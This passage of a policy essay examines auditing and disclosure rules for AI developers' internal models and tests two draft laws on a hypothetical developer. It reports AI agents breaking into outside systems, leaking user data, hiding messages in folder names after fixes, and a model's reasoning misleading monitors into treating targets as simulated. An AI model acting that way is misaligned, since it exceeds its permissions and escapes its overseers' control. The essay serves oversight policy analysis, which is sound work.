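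Accounts can be correct even if the audit was deficient, and inspectors pick many audits because they look risky. *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), from the Center for Audit Quality, an industry body, cautions against treating inspection findings as a comprehensive assessment of a firm.

The recent improvement is also open to doubt. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) calculates that the earlier trend would have produced a rate of 17%, and objects that the PCAOB has not explained why the actual fall was much larger. *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* (Accounting Today) notes that the board and its inspection programme had mostly changed by then. The rates alone don't show whether the audits improved or the inspectors became more lenient.

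AI auditors have no agreed standards and little experience, so they would start well behind accountants. Even at some large accounting firms, inspectors still find serious gaps in a third of the audits they select for review. A law that only required developers to hire an auditor would therefore probably not be enough, and someone would have to inspect the AI auditors too.

The ban on consulting should also keep a firm that supplies a developer's test environments, as Irregular does, from auditing the tests that run in them, because the firm would be checking its own work.

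### What developers should disclose, and to whom

Charnock and colleagues sort the information that developers should disclose about internal models into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. If a developer can't disclose everything, they would start with four items:

- how the internal models' abilities differ from those of models on sale
- which safeguards apply to them
- which worrying behaviours the developer monitors, and how it plans to respond
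- what proportion of changes to its training pipeline (the system that produces new models) a human expert reviews

They recommend a report at least every 90 days, and sooner if internal use changes significantly. A separate report works better than a chapter in a newly released model's safety document, because much internal work doesn't contribute to any particular release. The state laws' quarterly summaries already follow a similar timetable.

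Charnock and colleagues leave the exact division between audiences to future work. Their general advice is to give the public a summary and to give regulators and trusted reviewers the sensitive details. Applied to examples from each category, it might work like this:

| Category | Public | Regulator | Auditor only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Main differences from models on sale; some benchmark scores | Share of computing that goes to internal models; links to unannounced models | Full test results and access to the models |
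| Usage | Kinds of task | How long models work without human direction | Training pipeline and samples of agents' logs |
| Safety mitigations | General methods of training and monitoring | Results of attempts to fool the monitors | Design of the monitors and weaknesses not yet fixed |
| Governance | Forbidden uses; how staff can raise concerns | Number and seniority of staff with access; recent incidents | Access lists and records of individual decisions |

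Developers have legitimate reasons for secrecy. A rival that saw a sudden rise in a developer's internal computing could infer that a large training run had begun, and might speed up its own research. Charnock and colleagues reply that developers can publish less precise figures, delay publication, or give the numbers only to people bound by confidentiality agreements.

Security is a more serious concern, since an attacker or a misaligned model could use a description of the monitors to avoid them. The paper distinguishes training methods that shape a model's behaviour, which developers can usually describe safely, from the safeguards that catch violations. Developers should share details of those safeguards only with trusted reviewers, through secure channels like those that auditors in other industries already use.

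Some developers will be embarrassed by the facts and may not want outsiders to know, for example, that agents work for days without supervision. Having to publish bad results could also discourage them from looking for problems. Confidential reviews discourage them less, though a regulator may still object to what it reads. Charnock and colleagues think that risk is worth accepting, because a developer benefits from finding a weakness before it causes an incident.

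These replies are convincing but incomplete, because they leave the public with summaries that are hard to interpret. "Coding assistance" could mean a tool that completes lines of code or an agent that can rewrite the whole codebase. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could understate its risks if nobody can check. They consider the incentive to mislead weak because written claims could later be used against the developer, but that will deter a developer only if it expects someone to discover the truth.

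### How an auditor could test the claims

An auditor would first check that the public summary agrees with the confidential versions. She would then look for what the developer had left out. Financial auditors search for unrecorded debts by examining later payments, and an AI auditor could similarly trace large amounts of computing to the models on the developer's list. Any computing she couldn't match to a model would need an explanation.

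Auditors can check claims about usage by sampling. Suppose a developer says that experts review 80% of changes to its training pipeline. If the claim were true, an auditor who picked 200 changes at random would expect to find reviews of about 160. If she found only 110, the claim would almost certainly be false. She would still want to know whether reviewers had spent five seconds or an hour on each change, even if she found all 160 reviews.

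For safety mitigations, she would need to check both where the monitors operate and how well they work. For example, an excellent result for the monitors on OpenAI's internal coding agents in July would not have revealed that the company was leaving the hacking evaluations unmonitored.

Governance is harder to test because what people do under pressure may differ greatly from written policies. An auditor could pick past alerts and trace each one from the monitoring tool to the person who decided how to respond. At OpenAI, this would have led from the alert of 27 June to the advice that the evaluation did not need to stop. The auditor could then have asked who had the authority to overrule that advice and what they had known.

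### Following procedures is not the same as being safe

An auditor can approve a company's accounts without recommending its shares, because a company can report its finances accurately and still be heading for bankruptcy. Similarly, an AI auditor could confirm that a developer followed its procedures without concluding that its models are safe.

An auditor could verify from logs that Anthropic ran its 24-hour stress test of Claude Mythos Preview. But two competent experts with the same records might disagree about whether 24 hours was enough, because that is a technical judgement about the model, the tests and the damage a mistake could cause.

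A test of internal controls is closer to a safety judgement, because the auditor checks whether a control is well designed as well as whether people use it. But controls that stopped every attack in a test may fail against a more capable model.

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy argue that there is no settled science of assessing frontier models. Models reach the top scores on benchmarks, which then no longer distinguish between them. Test results often omit their margin of error, and a certificate may not apply after the system changes. These are reasons for caution about safety certificates, but an auditor can still check whether a developer ran the tests it promised.

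A law should therefore require two separate reports. The first would cover whether the developer's statements were accurate and whether it followed its procedures. The second would assess the remaining danger, state how uncertain that assessment is, and expire when the model gains important new abilities or tools. Different organisations could write them, since they require different skills. If one report covered both, a developer could present good record-keeping as proof that its model is safe.

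The public could easily mistake Illinois's annual audits, which will mostly be of the first kind, for an assurance of safety.

### Voluntary reviews and the White House accord

METR has already carried out several outside checks on internal use, which Charnock and colleagues describe. A METR researcher spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring and securing its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic also shared internal documents and answered questions for another review, of the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. In 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the first assessment of internal risks across several companies.

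These reviews show that developers can give outsiders access without publishing their secrets. But the reviews are voluntary, so a developer that dislikes one can decline the next. Nguyen and colleagues point out that outside evaluators generally get access at the company's discretion and under a confidentiality agreement.

The White House has tried to make outside checks more regular. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. A company sets controls on its models during training and deployment, an internal team checks them, an external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee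 receives the reports. The controls should also stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.

The accord set no deadlines at first. In December the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have the board committee meet by the same date. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

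So the companies may hire auditors a month before they have minimum standards to audit against. This could work if the auditors help expose weak standards, but an auditor that helps write them would later be checking its own advice. The board committee resembles the independent directors who hire a listed company's auditor. But a listed company must publish its auditor's opinion, and the PCAOB can inspect the auditor's work. The four layers include no equivalent of either.

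The accord creates no legal duties, so a company that missed a deadline would mainly face embarrassment. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. According to the accord's text, the measures might eventually belong in law.

### Proposals for an AI version of FINRA

FINRA writes rules for brokerages, inspects them, and can fine or expel them, all under the SEC's supervision. On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He suggests that industry provide most of the money, because good evaluators and large-scale tests are expensive. The board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community, so companies would fund the body without necessarily controlling it.

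The AI standards body proposed by Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis would decide which models count as frontier models by their scores on benchmarks that it would update regularly. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The body would consult developers about the tests at first, then write its own secret ones so that companies couldn't train their models to pass. It could also coordinate a slowdown in development if the danger became serious enough. Hassabis hoped to launch it by the end of the year, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026).

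The Treasury was working on its own version. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg story based on anonymous sources, says that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a plan for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC. AI companies had complained about improvised government interventions, such as the export controls that led Anthropic to disable two models temporarily. The plan would give these companies and Wall Street firms a larger part in setting safety standards. The story does not specify how the regulator would test models, who would pay for it or what the SEC would do. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, explains that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory bodies and oversee them.

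Hassabis won support from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and praise from his rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, preferred the idea to direct government regulation of frontier models. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, accepted the practical case for starting with voluntary reviews but wanted a precise plan for making them compulsory. He also called for independent audits to check whether companies had met the standards.

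Critics can find much to fault in FINRA's record. A former FINRA head of enforcement said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay occasional fines than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted" but labelled none in the first year, although a consulting firm that works on securities lawsuits counted at least 13 that deserved it. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, accepts a narrow role for self-regulatory bodies, but not as a substitute for public oversight.

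Nguyen and colleagues compare industry funding to credit-rating agencies taking fees from the companies whose debt they rated, a practice that damaged public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA guards against industry influence with a board on which public members outnumber industry members. That safeguard may not last if the small news site Bureaucracy Times is right that FINRA has asked the SEC to approve an industry majority. Nguyen and colleagues would let AI companies pay for shared testing tools but not for writing the standards.

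For internal models, the timing of the reviews is a bigger problem than the funding. Hassabis would start them shortly before release, so OpenAI's research prototype would never have needed one. He also encourages developers to maintain strong internal cybersecurity and vet important staff, which would help. But to check internal use, the body would need to review developers on a regular schedule and have a right to see models they don't plan to sell.

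### Private power and federal control

An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns that a self-regulatory body may not stay self-regulatory. In the 1930s the SEC's chairman, William O. Douglas, wanted stock exchanges to lead while the government kept its "shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". Self-regulation left gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC more power to approve, change and override the exchanges' rules. Private bodies still did much of the daily work, but the government increasingly decided how they did it.

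Cato accepts that some of this was justified, because these bodies have great power over their members. A brokerage that FINRA expels can hardly stay in business. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court concluded at an early stage that FINRA probably could not expel a member through a fast-track process before the SEC reviewed the merits. An AI body that could block a release might likewise destroy billions of dollars in value, so courts would probably expect close government supervision.

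This creates a dilemma for supporters of self-regulation. A private body with little supervision could use public power without being accountable for it, but heavy supervision would bring the delays and appeals that the body was meant to avoid.

Cato proposes several specialised private bodies, each overseen by a federal agency with expertise in its subject. One for cybersecurity might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. Competing evaluators could develop better tests and expose lenient evaluators by auditing each other's work. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing centre, would set common thresholds and minimum tests, partly to stop developers from choosing the easiest evaluator. Private bodies could test and audit, but a public agency would have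 to make or promptly review any decision to compel disclosure, punish a developer or suspend a model.

Supporters of a single body have some answers. Sacks compares it with direct regulation, and even a closely supervised private body might hire experts and update its tests faster than a government department. Hassabis would involve federal agencies and national laboratories from the start and encourage outside auditors to help, so the body he proposes would not do everything itself. Nguyen and colleagues think a body under the SEC could be reasonable. They would divide it by function, with separate groups to write safety standards, run the testing tools and evaluate models. This addresses conflicts of interest without creating a regulator for every subject.

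Specialised bodies also fit some internal risks poorly. The cybersecurity body would clearly handle the Hugging Face intrusion, but an agent that quietly corrupts its successor's training data might fall outside every body's remit. CAISI could cover such cases only with a wider role than Cato gives it, and its director resigned in July after about three months. Several bodies would also need access to the same secret models, which would increase the risk of theft. Nguyen and colleagues warn that even one evaluator with access to every leading developer's unreleased models would be among the world's most valuable targets for spies.

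Cato's distinction between testing and coercion is more useful than its division by subject. An outside auditor who finds that a model has got past a barrier should be able to tell the regulator immediately, but not to close a research programme. A full hearing could take months, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face four days after their tests resumed. Cato suggests fixed deadlines for agency review and interim safeguards during appeals. For internal models, Congress could also let the agency order a short halt immediately. A temporary halt would harm a developer far less than expulsion harms a brokerage, so it should require less procedure beforehand.

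## Two draft rules tried on one developer

Thresholds, access conditions, leak reports and audits all impose burdens, and it is hard to judge whether those burdens are justified without trying the measures together. This section tries them on Larkfield, a hypothetical AI developer with 3,000 staff and 400 contractors. Larkfield shares its best model with 12 partner firms, where 900 people use it, but the model is not on general sale. The model uses 60% of the computing power that Larkfield devotes to its own work, and its agents can change the systems that train new models.

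The light draft has three rules:

1. Within 15 days of its staff starting to use a frontier model, a developer must tell the regulator that the model exists.
2. It must take reasonable care that only people it has approved can use the model.
3. If the model acts on an outside system without the owner's permission, the developer must tell the regulator within 72 hours of learning of it.

The heavy draft also has three:

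1. A developer must register a model before using it extensively, which means with more than 100 users or more than 10% of its internal computing. The registration lists the model's tasks, its permissions and every firm with access. The developer must update it within 15 days of a change.
2. Before extensive use begins, an outside auditor must check access, containment and monitoring. The developer must then send the regulator the model's test scores every quarter. If they have risen 20% above those of the version last audited, it must get a new audit within 60 days.
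3. The developer must report any leak to the regulator within 72 hours of learning of it. If the model has entered an outside system or a copy of its weights has got out, the developer must also meet all the public obligations of a release within 30 days.

Even the light draft's notice would tell a regulator something new, since New York's registration identifies developers but not their models.

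### One year at Larkfield

Suppose the model is ready on 1 January. Under the light draft, everyone can start using it at once, and Larkfield has until 16 January to send its notice. Under the heavy draft, no more than 100 of the 4,300 people at Larkfield and its partners can use it until the auditor has finished. Eight weeks seems a reasonable guess for the audit, since Anthropic initially gave METR eight weeks, with an option to extend, to investigate its models' break-ins. The limit would then last until 26 February.

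Larkfield might be tempted to skip the wait. New York's regulator can fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to register, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). At that rate the fine for eight weeks would be $56,000, so the heavy draft would need a much larger penalty to deter Larkfield.

The table assumes that Larkfield obeys whichever draft applies, that no other law does, and that it notices each leak after ten days.

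| Date | Event | Light draft requires | Heavy draft requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 March | A contractor shares a login | Reasonable care, but no report | Report by 23 March |
| 1 May | A thirteenth partner joins, with 75 users | Nothing | Updated registration by 16 May |
| 15 July | Small updates take the model more than 20% above the audited version | Nothing | Scores at the end of September; new audit by 29 November |
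| 20 August | An agent enters another company's system | Report by 2 September | Report by 2 September; public obligations by 29 September |
| 1 October | The model's outputs start to train a public product | Nothing | Updated registration by 16 October |

**The shared login.** The light draft requires Larkfield to be careful about access but not to report a failure, so the regulator would have no reason to ask how careful it had been. The heavy draft requires a report, but only once Larkfield finds out about the failure, which can take a while. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, describes how outsiders got into Claude Mythos Preview in April. One was a contractor for Anthropic, and the group guessed the model's location from information that had leaked earlier. They had been using the model since its release and still had access when the story came out.

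Under the light draft, Larkfield could go from 12 partners to 200 without telling anyone. The heavy draft requires a running list of partners, so the total stays visible even if Larkfield adds firms one at a time. But adding a partner doesn't trigger a new audit, so the auditor may never have looked at the new firm's security.

Starting in March, Larkfield updates the model on the 15th of each month, and each update raises its test scores by 4%. No single update looks important, but the gains compound to 17% after four updates and 22% after five.

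The state laws let a developer choose its own test for which changes to report. If Larkfield compared each version only with the one before, it would never see a rise of more than 4%. The heavy draft avoids this by comparing every version with the audited one, but it is slow. The June scores are just under the limit, the model crosses it on 15 July, and the September scores show a gain of 32%. The new audit is due 137 days after the crossing. Kwon and Casper also note that one assessed model can split into several variants that change differently. Larkfield would therefore have to report scores for all of them, or its fastest-improving variant could go unnoticed.

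In August, an agent finds a stranger's password online and uses it to get into a small company's database. By then the model scores 27% higher than the version the auditor saw in February, so that audit is poor evidence of what the model can now do.

Both drafts require the same report, which could be short. The text of SB 53 on Counsel Stack requires such a report to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description and whether it involved internal use. The heavy draft then requires Larkfield to publish full safety information about a model that outsiders still can't use, which seems excessive when Larkfield controls every copy. Neither draft requires Larkfield to tell the company whose database its agent entered, or to stop the agent's work.

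A confidential report would still improve on what happened in 2026. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for health statistics on 18 June. The public learned of it 98 days later from Australia's prime minister, who said OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four of Irregular's customers announced their related breaches separately over seven weeks. Under the light draft, a regulator would have had all four reports by early August.

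**The public product.** In October Larkfield begins training a chatbot on the model's outputs, and it releases it for sale on 2 November. The light draft doesn't cover this. Under the heavy draft the regulator hears about the new task 17 days before the chatbot goes on sale, but nobody has to check whether the chatbot has inherited any of the model's flaws.

OpenAI's technical report gives some reason to worry about what models pick up in training. Some of OpenAI's agents had trained while agents could leave each other messages on an internal service. Within days of OpenAI's fixes in early July, those agents had found another way to pass messages, by hiding them in folder names. An unwanted habit seems to have carried over from training into later work, though the case is only a rough parallel because the agents had not learned the habit from another model's outputs.

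### What each draft costs and catches

To compare the drafts over the whole year, assume that Larkfield has a 50% chance of noticing each of its two leaks, the shared login and the break-in. If it misses one, the autumn auditor has a 40% chance of finding it, on the last day of the audit. Assume also that the February audit does not improve Larkfield's monitoring, which simplifies the arithmetic but understates the benefit of the heavy draft.

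| Result over the year | Light draft | Heavy draft | How to get the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filings if nobody discovers a leak | 1 | 7 | Light: the notice. Heavy: the registration, two updates and four sets of scores |
| Filings if someone discovers both leaks | 2 | 10 | Light adds one leak report. Heavy adds two, plus the public safety information |
| Outside audits | 0 | 2 | One before extensive use and one in the autumn |
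| Days of delay before extensive use | 0 | 56 | One eight-week audit |
| Chance that nobody discovers the break-in by 31 December | 50% | 30% | Heavy: 50% × 60% |
| Average days until the regulator hears of the break-in | 73 | 67 | An undiscovered break-in counts as 133 days, the time left in the year |
| Events unknown to the regulator at the end of the year, out of five | 4.5 | 0.6 | Averages; the light draft can reveal only the break-in |

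The heavy draft does much better on the last row, mostly because the regulator learns about the new partner, the accumulated updates and the chatbot from Larkfield's own filings, even if nobody discovers a leak.

The heavy draft does surprisingly little to speed up news of the break-in. If Larkfield notices the break-in itself, the regulator hears after 13 days under either draft. If it doesn't, the regulator hears after 133 days under the light draft. Under the heavy draft, the auditor may find the break-in, but the regulator still hears after 104 days at best. With the two cases weighted equally, the average under the light draft is 73 days. The heavy draft shortens some of the 133-day delays to 104 days, which lowers the average by only about six days.

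### If Larkfield notices more leaks, or fewer

The 50% is a placeholder, since nobody knows how often developers notice leaks. When Anthropic searched its records in July, it missed a fourth break-in, from January, which it came across in August while collecting records for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. This wider search found the same four break-ins and nothing else as serious.

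On 25 September, two months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, it was still trying to establish everything its agents had done, according to *Exclusive-OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026). That day OpenAI said its agents had also leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. By early October it had alerted more than 100 organisations to unauthorised activity and was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data, according to *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity* (Free Press Journal, 2026).

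The next table changes only Larkfield's chance of noticing a leak.

| Chance that Larkfield notices a leak | Break-in never discovered: light / heavy | Average days until the regulator hears: light / heavy | Events unknown to the regulator: light / heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% / 54% | 121 / 111 | 4.9 / 1.1 |
| 50% | 50% / 30% | 73 / 67 | 4.5 / 0.6 |
| 90% | 10% / 6% | 25 / 24 | 4.1 / 0.1 |

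Better monitoring matters more than the choice of draft, at least for the break-in. Raising Larkfield's chance of noticing the break-in from 50% to 90% cuts the average wait under the light draft by 48 days. That is eight times the reduction from switching to the heavy draft without improving monitoring.

The auditor is also more useful when monitoring is worse. If monitoring has a 10% chance of discovering the break-in, the heavy draft raises the chance of discovery by 36 percentage points, so about three developers like Larkfield would have to go through the process for one extra discovery. If monitoring has a 50% chance, it would take five developers, and at 90% it would take 25. Each developer would wait eight weeks before using its model extensively.

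These figures may overstate the auditor's ability to find leaks, because they assume that a leak Larkfield missed is no harder for the auditor to find than any other. The same evidence could mislead both. Anthropic tested whether a new set of monitors, which read a model's written reasoning after the fact, would have caught its models' break-ins. They would have missed the one by Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitors to conclude that its targets were simulated. An auditor who relied on similar tools might find almost none of the leaks that the developer had missed. The heavy draft would then be no better than the light one at revealing the break-in.

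### Is the eight-week wait worth it?

In this example, the February audit causes all the delay but none of the extra discoveries, which come from the autumn audit. A law could keep the autumn audit, drop the wait and get the same results. The wait is worthwhile only if the February audit prevents leaks or improves the monitoring.

If the February audit raised Larkfield's chance of noticing a leak from 50% to 80%, the chance that nobody discovered the break-in would fall to 12%, and the regulator would hear of it after 35 days on average. The real cases give mixed evidence on whether an audit would have prevented the leak. An outside auditor could have found the open internet connection in Anthropic's tests, but could easily have missed the unknown flaw that OpenAI's agents used.

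The wait could also be much longer than eight weeks. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits, but only from 2030. According to a California Assembly analysis, the delay was meant to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. If Larkfield had to wait three months before its auditor could start, extensive use would begin nearly five months late.

So the light draft should appeal to a reader who thinks developers already notice nine in ten leaks, or who doubts that auditors would find the rest. It should also appeal to someone who thinks the delay does harm. If Larkfield's partners were using the model to repair hospital software, for example, eight weeks without it could leave the hospitals open to attack.

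The case for the heavy draft is stronger if developers are likely to miss most leaks, or if a single bad leak could do far more damage than many delayed projects. One extra discovery might then justify making 25 developers wait eight weeks each. The heavy draft also makes sense if break-ins are less of a worry than gradual change, such as a model getting much stronger between audits or passing its flaws to a product.

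That last reader doesn't need the whole heavy draft, though, because the registration updates and quarterly scores reveal the new partner, the stronger model and the chatbot. A law could add both to the light draft without making Larkfield wait for anyone. But Larkfield would be scoring its own tests, and without an auditor the regulator would have to take the results on trust.
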